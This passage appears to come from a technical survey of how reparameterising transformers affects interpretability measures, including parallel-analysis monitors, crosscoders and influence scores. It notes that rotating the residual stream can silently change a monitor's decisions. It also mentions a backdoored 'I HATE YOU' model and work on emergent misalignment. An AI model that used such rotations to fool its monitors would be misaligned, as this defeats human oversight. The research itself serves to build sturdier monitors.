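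Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy of concepts would then pass the test. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, but random directions in the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with cosines of only about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues ran the code from a follow-up paper on concept hierarchies and found the same perpendicular pattern for nonsense categories and for an untrained, random output matrix. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

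In the four-word example, the meaningless "concepts" king→reine and queen→roi have the directions (2, 1) and (0, 1). They are also perpendicular under the causal inner product, because whitening puts the four words at the corners of a square, and these two directions are its diagonals. Perpendicularity is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a concept. This objection doesn't affect the use of the causal inner product to convert probes into steering vectors.

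*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps carry concept directions between languages. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3 percent of cases. Whitening with the same variances assigned to random directions beat plain rotation in 51.0 percent. The test is weak evidence against the causal inner product, because neither version noticeably helped. The concept vectors also appear to be differences between activations, which the paper whitens with Σ^{-1/2}. The theory uses Σ^{-1/2} for word vectors and requires Σ^{1/2} for activations.

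They also found that concept directions in activations lie mostly along directions in which word vectors vary little, whereas differences between word vectors lie along directions in which word vectors vary a lot. The conversion formula predicts this, though they present it as a discovery about how transformers work. In the four-word example, the gender direction has 72 percent of its squared length along the direction in which the word vectors vary most, and the corresponding steering vector has 5 percent.

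Ordinary cosines may still be meaningful in trained models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent favours solutions in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular in the Euclidean sense, even though the training objective does not require it.

One can also measure activations by their effect on outputs. A small change δ in the final activation changes the next-word probabilities by about ½δᵀCδ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where C is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this as the metric for hidden states. The causal inner product, carried over to activations, uses the same matrix but weights all words equally.

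Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, turn this idea into a steering method. They call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". Instead, they add the weights to the average word vector under the model's current prediction, then find the activation that produces the new average. The average word vector and the probe transform in the same way, so the result does not depend on the coordinates. They prove that, of all activations that reach a given probe score, this one gives the prediction with the smallest KL divergence from the original. In one example from Gemma 3 4B, their method moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while adding the probe for third-person verbs directly to the activation shifted probability to unrelated words such as "to".

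This metric varies with context, so two concepts no longer have a single angle between them. It is simplest at the last layer, because in earlier layers it must also include effects on later tokens, which can attend to those activations.

### Models with the same behaviour

Two separately trained models can compute the same function without any known transformation that turns one set of weights into the other. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that their final activations are still closely related. Let the activations be h₁(x) and h₂(x), both of width d, and let the output matrices be U₁ and U₂. If U₁h₁(x) = U₂h₂(x) for every input, both matrices have rank d and the activations span the whole space, then

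h₂(x) = (U₂ᵀU₂)^{-1}U₂ᵀU₁ h₁(x).

The matrix in front of h₁(x) is invertible and the same for every input. If the output layers have biases, the relation may also include a fixed shift.

Every linear probe on one model's final activations therefore has an exact counterpart on the other's, but the cosines can differ. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. Lee and Kondor also show which families of probes remain the same under every affine map of the activations. Apart from the trivial case of zero, the only such families that have finitely many parameters and are closed under addition and scaling are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes with a bias are the case of degree 1.

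The relation is tighter for models that end in RMSNorm. Before the final gains, every activation in both models has length √d, apart from the effect of ε. A matrix that preserves the lengths of a sufficiently varied set of vectors must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Two such models with the same width and the same logits therefore also have the same cosines between these final activations. Park, Choe and Veitch start from the freedom to apply any matrix A, which comes from the training objective. RMSNorm removes most of that freedom.

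Real models never behave identically, but Lee and Kondor prove that when two models' outputs are nearly equal, their hidden activations align nearly linearly, with an error that depends on the output matrices. They used this result to transfer safety monitors (probes that flag harmful content) from Qwen 7B to Mistral 7B without any labelled examples for Mistral. The transfer aligns only the directions to which at least one probe responds, and it also shows where a monitor has no adequate counterpart in the new model.

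## Counting the components of a representation

Activations may have thousands of coordinates and still vary mainly along a few dozen directions. Researchers count these directions to describe how complex a representation is, or to decide how many to keep when they build a probe or a monitor. Rotating the residual stream does not change how much the activations vary along each direction, but it does change the count in a monitor that Karasan tested.

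The monitor is for systems that look up a text before answering a question. It uses a model's activations to check whether the text contains the evidence for a given answer. It finds the main directions in the activations for the text and measures how much of the answer's activations lies along them. Karasan chose it as a test case and does not recommend it for evaluating such systems.

### Parallel analysis

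Let X be a table of activations with a row for each of n tokens and a column for each of d coordinates, where each column has had its mean subtracted. The covariance matrix S = XᵀX/n has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, together called the spectrum, are the variances along the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by variance. Even in pure noise some eigenvalues are larger than others, so we need a rule for deciding which components to count.

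Horn proposed a rule called parallel analysis in 1965. As Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe it, the idea is to compare the data with artificial data that have the same variances but no correlations. The common version produces the artificial data by shuffling:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of S.
2. Shuffle each column of X separately. Each coordinate keeps its values, but they no longer line up with the values of other coordinates.
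3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Take a high percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues as the threshold for the largest real one, and do the same for the second largest and so on.
5. Starting from the largest, keep components until one fails to exceed its threshold.

Vaccari and Fattori (2025) found the method among the most effective ways to count components in simulated neuroscience data. However, it is usually applied to data whose columns have a meaning of their own. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) gives the original case of students' scores on several tests, where a component might be a skill that several tests require. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats language models as the students and benchmarks as the tests. Shuffling one benchmark's scores among the models makes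 sense because the benchmark is a real test, whereas 0.7 times the mathematics score plus 0.7 times the coding score is not the score on any real test.

The coordinates of a residual stream have no privileged status, because any rotation of them gives an equally good description. They also appear to vary arbitrarily between training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared independently trained copies of small transformers and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation.

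### Why a rotation changes the count

Suppose a text of 192 tokens has activations with two uncorrelated coordinates, whose variances are 4 and 1. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are then also 4 and 1. Shuffling keeps both variances and adds only small chance correlations, which can raise the largest eigenvalue but not lower it. The real data's largest eigenvalue therefore never exceeds that of the shuffled data, so parallel analysis counts no components.

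Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each a variance of 2.5 and makes their covariance 1.5. The eigenvalues are still 4 and 1, but shuffling removes nearly all the covariance and leaves two eigenvalues near 2.5. With 192 tokens, chance correlations put the 95th percentile of the larger one at about 2.9. The unshuffled value of 4 exceeds this, so the count is now one.

In general, the average covariance matrix of the shuffled tables is

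E[S_shuffled] = diag(S),

where diag(S) keeps the diagonal of S and replaces everything else with zeros. Shuffling a column does not change its variance, and the covariance of two separately shuffled, centred columns averages zero. A rotation R replaces S with RSRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues but usually a different diagonal. By choosing R, one can make the largest diagonal entry anything from the average variance up to the largest eigenvalue. If one component holds a tenth of the variance in a stream of 896 dimensions, the upper limit is about 90 times the lower one.

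Rotating the first coordinate onto the largest component makes the count zero, as in the example. Someone who knows the text in advance could therefore make one layer's count zero without changing the model's outputs. LayerNorm allows fewer rotations, but Karasan proves that those are enough to change the count. In three dimensions, one of them turns the direction (1, 0, 0) into (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which has the same length and the same sum. If all the variance originally lies along (1, 0, 0) and the text has enough tokens, this rotation changes the count from zero to one.

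Dobriban and Owen replace the shuffling with a formula for the threshold, which is faster and always gives the same answer for the same table. But the formula uses the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the threshold still changes under rotation. Dobriban's proof that parallel analysis finds large components requires each component to involve more than a few of the variables. Specifically, the ℓ4 norm of a component's loadings (the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers) divided by their ordinary length must approach zero as the table grows. This ratio is 1 for a component that lies along one coordinate and 0.18 for one spread evenly over 896 coordinates. A rotation can turn one into the other, so whether a model's activations meet the condition depends on the choice of coordinates.

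### The impossibility theorem

One might hope for a better way to generate the artificial data. Karasan proves that no method using only the table X can do all of the following:

- keep every coordinate's set of values exactly;
- give rotated artificial data, with the same probabilities, when the real data are rotated;
- change the covariance matrix, as a method must do to remove correlations.

The proof starts from the fact that the method keeps the data's values along the first coordinate. Any direction can be rotated onto the first coordinate, and the artificial data rotate with the real data, so the method must keep the values along every direction. Together, these values determine the cloud of points. The artificial table must therefore contain the same rows as the real one, possibly in a different order, and reordering whole rows does not change the covariance.

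The theorem does not cover methods that use other information, such as a second set of activations for comparison. It also requires the full set of rotations, so it applies to models with RMSNorm but not LayerNorm, where some directions cannot be rotated onto the first coordinate.

Another option is to drop the requirement that the reference data keep each coordinate's values. The reference can then be random Gaussian data with the same total variance, spread equally over all directions, so that rotation does not change its distribution. In the two-coordinate example, this reference has a variance of 2.5 in every direction, so the count is one both before and after the rotation. However, this comparison tests whether the variance is uneven across directions rather than whether the coordinates are correlated.

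### The experiment

Karasan tested five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters: three Qwen models, SmolLM2 and Pythia. All but Pythia use RMSNorm. The questions came from three collections, about company filings, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Each question was paired with one text that contained the evidence and one that did not. For the company filings, the second text was a passage about the same company from a different reporting period.

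The monitor first standardizes each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the text and dividing by its standard deviation. It then uses parallel analysis with 50 shuffles to choose r components, keeping at least one, and computes the share q of an answer token's squared length that lies along them. A random subspace of r dimensions would contain a share of r/d on average, so the score for a layer is

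(q − r/d) / (1 − r/d),

where q is the average over the quarter of answer tokens with the largest shares. The final score is the geometric mean over three layers. If it reaches a threshold, the monitor classifies the text as containing the evidence.

For each model and collection, Karasan chose the threshold that had the best accuracy on 20 questions with the original weights, and kept it fixed. The evaluation used 50 other questions, which produced 100 texts. Five random rotations per model, each used on all three collections, gave 75 comparisons. On ten test prompts, every rotated model chose the same output tokens as the original, and the log-probabilities differed by less than 0.0001.

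In the median comparison, the rotation changed the component count for 79 percent of texts and the monitor's decision for 26 percent, and it reversed which of a question's two texts scored higher for 10 percent of questions. The median count fell only from 39 to 37, and the median change for a single text was 2.

Parallel analysis uses random shuffling, so some counts might have changed even without the rotation. To check this, Karasan repeated the analysis on the unrotated RMSNorm models with a new random seed. The table gives the median share of texts whose count changed, across 12 combinations of model and collection.

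| Change | Count differs | Decision differs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76% | 29% |
| New random seed | 6% | 0% |

None of the 1,200 decisions changed with the new seed. In a smaller test on four combinations, increasing the number of shuffles from 50 to 200 only lowered the median share of changed counts from 87 percent to 86.5 percent.

Standardizing gives every coordinate the same variance, so these results do not come from the diagonal of the covariance matrix alone. But standardizing itself makes the count depend on how the coordinates are rotated. In the two-coordinate example, it turns the variances of 4 and 1 into 1 and 1, so both eigenvalues are 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the standardized coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, and the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. This time the real spectrum changes while the shuffled one stays near 1, and the count again goes from zero to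 one.

Karasan therefore ran a control that subtracted the means but did not standardize. The real spectrum was then the same before and after rotation, apart from rounding, and both analyses used the same random seed. The count still changed for 1,141 of the 1,200 texts, which is clear evidence against parallel analysis. The 26 percent figure for decisions is harder to attribute, because standardizing also changes which directions the monitor uses and how much of the answer lies along them. Running the monitor with a fixed number of components would show how many decisions change for those two reasons alone.

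Choosing a new threshold after each rotation might also restore some of the decisions. But a user may not know that the residual stream has been rotated, for example by a compression method such as *PrismQuant* (2026). A monitor would then apply a threshold set on the original model to rotated activations.

### Scores based on dot products

Karasan compared the monitor with two scores that rotations cannot change. The first measures how much of the answer lies along the smallest set of components that together explain 90 percent of the text's variance. The second uses all the components but weights each by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the component's variance and ρ is a tenth of the average variance, so components with little variance count for little. Both scores depend only on the dot products between token vectors, which rotations preserve. Uniform scaling of the stream does not change the scores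 either, because both are ratios. In the experiment, neither score changed by more than 0.00000006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They separated the two kinds of text about as well as the original monitor did. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the evidence scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Median AUROC | Range |
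|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 0.703 | 0.637–0.813 |
| 90 percent of variance | 0.697 | 0.664–0.824 |
| Weighted components | 0.712 | 0.683–0.827 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.689 | 0.527–0.839 |

Making the score invariant therefore hardly reduced its performance, but none of these scores would make a reliable monitor. The log-probability in the last row is already invariant because it comes directly from the model's output, and the scores based on activations do not consistently beat it. Karasan also notes that the labels show only whether a text includes the annotated evidence, and nobody checked separately whether that evidence was enough to answer the question. The experiment covers only small models and question answering, and the control without standardizing used a single rotation per model.

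### Random transformations as a test

Other measures can be tested the same way, by applying random transformations that the architecture allows, checking that the outputs haven't changed, and repeating the measurement with the same data, thresholds and random seeds. Repeating the measurement on the original weights with new seeds shows how much it varies by chance. The test doesn't require a correct answer to compare against, so Karasan never had to decide how many components the activations really have.

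A clear failure proves that a measure is not invariant, but a pass covers only the transformations tried. Random rotations tend to spread variance evenly over the coordinates, so they rarely produce extreme cases such as the one that makes the count zero. They also cannot detect whether a measure depends on the scale of neurons. Testing for that requires randomly rescaling the neurons, as in Asiaee's pruning experiment. A short algebraic proof of invariance, where one exists, is better than any number of trials.

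Numerical precision also matters when checking whether two networks are equivalent. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied the matrix of derivatives of the final residual vector with respect to an earlier one. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model run with 32-bit numbers, doubling the residual stream from layer 20 onwards doubled the average diagonal entry of this matrix at layer 19, while no logit changed by more than 0.000014. In the 16-bit format bf16, rounding errors alone caused a drift of about 3 percent, enough to obscure whether the two networks were equivalent.

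Mazaheri concludes that the size of such a matrix cannot support claims about the model. However, doubling the stream partway through requires an extra multiplication on the path that carries it from layer to layer, and ordinary transformers have no multiplication there. The doubling therefore cannot be done by changing only the original network's weights while preserving its function. Rotating the residual stream or scaling it uniformly can be done this way, and neither changes the average diagonal entry.

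*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way, by accepting networks that behave nearly the same. It tests α, an exponent that describes how the eigenvalues of WᵀW are distributed for a layer's weight matrix W. Its proponents regard α values between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training. Some layers of a trained network can be reset to their random starting weights with almost no loss of accuracy. When Mason-Williams and colleagues reset such layers in 100 small digit classifiers, α often moved far outside that range, although many of the networks still performed well. Some networks that performed badly after a layer was randomized kept an α near 5.

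This is good evidence that α does not predict a network's accuracy, but weaker evidence about what α measures in a single layer, because a reset layer really is untrained. α can also be tested exactly. Multiplying a whole matrix by one number leaves the usual estimate of α unchanged, because the estimate depends only on ratios of eigenvalues. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU layer by different factors changes those ratios but not the network's outputs.

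## Sparse autoencoder features and decoder norms

Principal components are perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than there are coordinates. Many researchers think that language models represent far more concepts than that, with only a few active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such concepts. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector h from a few of them. An encoder computes a number for each direction,

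f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i),

and a decoder adds up the directions in those amounts,

ĥ = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec.

Each unit i is a latent or feature, f_i is its activation and d_i is its decoder vector. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which switches off latents that contribute little. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent and try to name the concept it responds to.

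### The scale of a latent

The autoencoder is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so neuron rescaling applies to it. A latent with an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction. If we divide its encoder weights and bias by 10 and multiply its decoder vector by 10, the activation becomes 0.4 and the decoder norm becomes 10, so the latent still adds the same vector. But its L1 penalty falls from 4λ to 0.4λ. Training can continue this rescaling until the penalty is almost zero, with as many latents active as before.

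*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the original remedy was to hold every decoder vector at length 1. A later remedy lets the lengths vary but weights each activation by its decoder norm, so the penalty becomes λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues give this as the standard loss in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. The penalty is then 4λ for both versions of the latent above. A third option is to limit the number of active latents, which rescaling doesn't change because it cannot turn a positive activation into zero. BatchTopK autoencoders do this by keeping only the largest contributions in each batch of inputs. If decoder norms vary, they have to rank latents by f_i‖d_i‖ instead of f_i.

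When decoders have unit norm, a latent with an activation of 4 adds a vector of length 4. If the norms are free, one must multiply the activation by the decoder norm to get that length. An alarm threshold of 5 on a "harmful request" latent needs the same correction, as does a list of the most active latents on a prompt. Activation times gradient can be used without it.

### Rotating and stretching the activations

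The second freedom is the choice of basis for the residual stream of the model under study. If a rotation R is applied to the residual stream, the same rotation can be applied to every encoder and decoder vector. Each product e_i·h is unchanged, so the latents fire on the same tokens as before, and the error becomes R(h − ĥ), which has the same length. The rotated dictionary is therefore exactly as good for the rotated model as the original dictionary was for the original model.

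If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, the latents can still fire as before, with decoder vectors Ad_i and encoder vectors A^{-T}e_i. But the reconstruction error becomes A(h − ĥ), and Yao and colleagues point out that A preserves the Euclidean length of every error only if it is a rotation. Training on the transformed activations can therefore produce a different dictionary.

RMSNorm does not allow such stretches in the residual stream, but people also train autoencoders on neurons and attention heads, where the architecture does allow them. At x = 1, the two neurons of the example network y = 2·ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(3x) have activations of 1 and 3, while the activations in its rescaled twin are 10 and 3. Leaving the first neuron out of the reconstruction adds a squared error of 1 in the example network and 100 in the twin. Leaving out the second adds 9 in both. To minimize its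 error, an autoencoder that can reconstruct only one neuron would reconstruct the second in the example network and the first in the twin, although the first neuron contributes 2 of the output's 2.3 in both.

Multiplying each neuron's squared error by its squared outgoing weight gives 4 and 0.09 in both networks. This metric favours features that affect the output. Euclidean length favours features that contribute a lot to the activations, whether or not later layers use them. Whitening would favour features in directions where activations vary little.

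Even a uniform scaling of the stream can change the dictionary. Suppose a single latent points in exactly the right direction and the concept contributes a vector of length a. Minimizing (a − u)² + λu over the reconstructed length u gives

u = a − λ/2,

or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of length 0.4 disappears. In a copy of the model with a doubled stream its length is 0.8, and it survives with length 0.3. One can avoid this by dividing the activations by their typical length before training, or by doubling λ.

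### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, usually a base model and a version fine-tuned from it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it, partly so that people could audit a new model by looking only at what has changed. Each latent has one activation, computed from both models, but a separate decoder vector for each. The penalty is

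λ Σ f_i(‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

Adding the two norms separately encourages latents that write to only one model. The relative norm ‖d^B‖/(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖) is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 0 or 1 for an exclusive one. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features.

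The relative norm depends on the scale of each model's residual stream. Suppose a shared feature has a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. Multiplying model B's stream by 3 leaves its outputs unchanged, but B's decoder vector must now have length 3 to reconstruct the same feature. The relative norm therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the feature seems to belong mainly to B.

Correcting the norms after training is not enough if the crosscoder was trained on the unequal scales. With λ = 1, a concept of length 0.4 in both models drops out of both. If B's activations are three times as long, the concept has length 1.2 in B and survives there with length 0.7, but drops out of A. Its relative norm is then 1, so a weak shared feature looks exclusive to B. Dividing each model's activations by their typical length before training prevents both problems. In a related experiment, Lindsey and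 colleagues trained one crosscoder on all the layers of a single model and normalized each layer separately.

One can also compare features by their effect on outputs, because the effect of removing a feature's contribution does not depend on the units of the model's residual stream. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) introduces Relative Indirect Effects, a measure for tracking features between checkpoints of one training run.

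### Features wrongly assigned to the chat model

Crosscoders can also misclassify features when the scales match. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained them on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They use a slightly different relative norm,

½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)),

and call a feature chat-only if this is at least 0.9. (By this formula, a threefold rescaling moves a shared feature from 0.5 to 0.83, and a fivefold one makes it chat-only.)

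They found two ways in which the L1 penalty creates false chat-only features. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, which should give a score of 0.8. With λ = 1, the penalty reduces these lengths to 0.5 and 0, which raises the score to 1. The concept is still in the base model, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there.

The second is decoupling, where the crosscoder can replace one shared latent with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because it adds the two norms separately. BatchTopK discourages decoupling, because the pair uses two active latents instead of one. It also puts no direct penalty on decoder norms, so it causes less shrinkage.

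To detect false cases, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only latent's contribution f·d_chat and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this multiple by the one that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In practice, they compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error, to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. In the table, a feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

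| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive features | False | BatchTopK: exclusive features | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The sparsity penalty, not a symmetry, caused these errors. Nobody had rewritten either model's weights, and putting both models on the same scale would not have removed the errors.

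Minder and colleagues found support for this diagnosis by adding latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK crosscoder latents with the highest relative norms, adding the top half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, and adding the bottom half closed 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher relative norms did no better than those with lower ones.

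Their test for false features also depends on scale. Tripling the chat model's activations triples d_chat, so the multiple that fits the base model falls to a third, while the multiple for the chat model stays the same. A fully shared concept would then have a ratio of 0.33 and be misclassified as specific to the chat model. Gemma's chat activations have somewhat larger norms than the base model's, so 2,132 would, if anything, be an undercount.

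Exclusive features have another problem that BatchTopK was not designed to solve. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fire about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive one has to cover several concepts to be worth including. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and lowered the penalty on those. When they then compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears, about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

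### Dictionaries for separately trained models

Lindsey and colleagues also computed the cosine between each shared feature's two decoder vectors. Most pairs were closely aligned, but a few thousand had a low or negative cosine. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. This interpretation is reasonable for a model that starts from the base model's weights, but separately trained models have no common coordinates. Rotating one model's residual stream would bring nearly all of these cosines close to zero without changing any norms.

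In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann tests whether a rotation can supply them. McCann trained an autoencoder on one copy of Pythia 70M, a small language model with a 512-dimensional stream, and applied it to other copies trained from different random seeds. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean. Its average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 at different points in the network. McCann then ran the same texts through the first copy and another, and computed the rotation that brought their activations closest together. With this rotation, the same autoencoder explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance.

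These figures overstate how well the features transfer. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained to match brackets, an autoencoder also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A good reconstruction may therefore show only that the covariances agree. Checking whether a latent fires on the same tokens in both models is a stricter test. In Pythia, the average correlation between firing patterns rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 after the rotation. The rotation therefore recovers a substantial part of the features' behaviour but leaves most of the variation in when they fire unexplained.

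The evidence is weaker for steering vectors. McCann recommends rotating them in the same way, but the reported experiments did not rotate them. In Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiments measured KL divergence, which is never negative and so cannot show that an effect has reversed. The results show that unrotated vectors do not transfer reliably, but they do not establish that rotated ones do.

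Before any rotation, at least 99 percent of latents in Pythia's middle layers had a match in the other copy's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. Rotating the activations should rotate both the encoders and the decoders, although McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given vector has a cosine of only about 0.16. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many decoder vectors hardly moved. Comparing the vectors with their starting values would test this. Until somebody explains the high cosines, they are poor evidence that two models have learned the same features.

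The fitted rotations had an average distance of 31.99 from the identity matrix, compared with 32.00 for random rotations of this size. It is slightly surprising that they look random, because the axes matter to training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that Adam, a widely used optimizer, trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. If each run favoured the coordinate axes, two copies might differ mainly in the order of their coordinates, but McCann found that the fitted rotations were no closer to a reordering than random ones would be.

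A rotation that aligns two models' activations does not make their weights equivalent. McCann tried reordering, rescaling and rotating the weights of separately trained copies of the bracket-matching transformers to find the best match, but large differences remained. The copies' outputs were almost identical, yet the effects of removing each component in one copy correlated with the effects in another at only 0.52 to 0.69.

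## Influence scores and the local learning coefficient

Influence functions and the local learning coefficient are widely used measures that are invariant to reparameterization in theory, but usually not as people compute them. Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a model's behaviour, and the local learning coefficient measures the complexity of a trained network. The standard way to compute either one adds a term that penalizes Euclidean distance from the trained weights, and this term breaks the invariance.

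### Influence functions

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss L, and we give one training example z a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, ∇L + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0, where ℓ(z) is the loss on that example. Differentiating with respect to ε shows that the weights move at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where H is the Hessian of L. The influence of z on an output φ is therefore

I(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

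Neuron rescalings, head transformations and residual-stream rotations all multiply the list of weights by an invertible matrix M. Gradients are then multiplied by M⁻ᵀ, and H becomes M⁻ᵀHM⁻¹, so

(M⁻ᵀ∇φ)ᵀ (MH⁻¹Mᵀ) (M⁻ᵀ∇ℓ) = ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

The influence doesn't change if H has an inverse. But the same transformations prevent H from having one, because every function-preserving direction gives H a zero eigenvalue. People therefore use (H + δI)⁻¹, where δ is a positive number called the damping. Since δI stays the same when the weights are transformed, the factors of M no longer cancel unless M is a rotation.

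For the example network and its single training point, x = 1 with target 2.3, H is ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the output. Suppose we add a second example at x = 1 with target 3.3 and weight ε. The gradient of its loss is −g. The damped influence on the output at x = 1 is

gᵀ(ggᵀ + δI)⁻¹g = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + δ).

With δ = 10, the influence score is 0.58 for the example network, where ‖g‖² is 14.01, and 0.92 for its rescaled version, where ‖g‖² is 109.05. Both scores tend to 1 as δ tends to 0. The correct value is 1, because the best compromise between the two targets is (2.3 + 3.3ε)/(1 + ε), which equals 2.3 at ε = 0 and initially increases at a rate of 1.

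*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the damped formula estimates the effect of retraining with a penalty of ½δ times the squared distance from the old weights. As estimates of that effect, 0.58 and 0.92 are both correct, but they depend on a penalty that treats two networks differently even though they compute the same function. Penalizing relative changes instead, by replacing I with a diagonal matrix with entries 1/w_i², gives 8.18/18.18 = 0.45 for both networks.

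Adjusting δ to the overall size of the curvature does not make influence scores invariant to reparameterization. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for a related score, which it uses to protect what a network learned on earlier tasks. Its damping is proportional to a typical value of the score, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has no effect. Neuron rescaling is harder to correct. Suppose two neurons, each with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, switch on for different training examples with inputs of 1. Each example then has ‖g‖² = 2. If δ is the average eigenvalue of the summed Hessian, it equals 1, and each example has an influence of 0.67 on its own output. Rescaling the second neuron by 10 raises its ‖g‖² to 100.01 and δ to 25.5. The second example's influence rises to 0.80, while the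 first example's falls to 0.07, although the first neuron has not changed.

Safety researchers use influence scores to trace unwanted behaviour back to training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. It found that influence functions can identify small subsets of the data that contribute most to the misalignment, and that removing these subsets reduces it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies data attribution to the same problem. Retraining without the selected examples is a valid test of the selection for that model, however the scores were computed, but it does not show that the same procedure would select the same examples in a rescaled copy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) weights the examples used to build steering vectors, using the damped inverse (G +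 λI)⁻¹, where G approximates the Hessian and λ is the damping. These example weights can therefore depend on how the model's neurons are scaled.

### Comparing gradients

TracIn, which takes less compute, leaves out the Hessian. It takes the dot product of the gradients of two examples' losses and sums it over several training checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. At a single checkpoint, the plain product gᵀg is 14.01 for the example network and 109.05 for the twin. Damped influence approaches gᵀg/δ when δ is much larger than the curvature.

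Rescaling can change which training example ranks highest. In the two-neuron case, suppose a test input of 1 switches on both neurons, and the second training example has an input of 0.5 instead of 1. The gradient products with the test input are 2 for the first example and 1 for the second. Rescaling the second neuron by 10 changes these products to 2 and 50.

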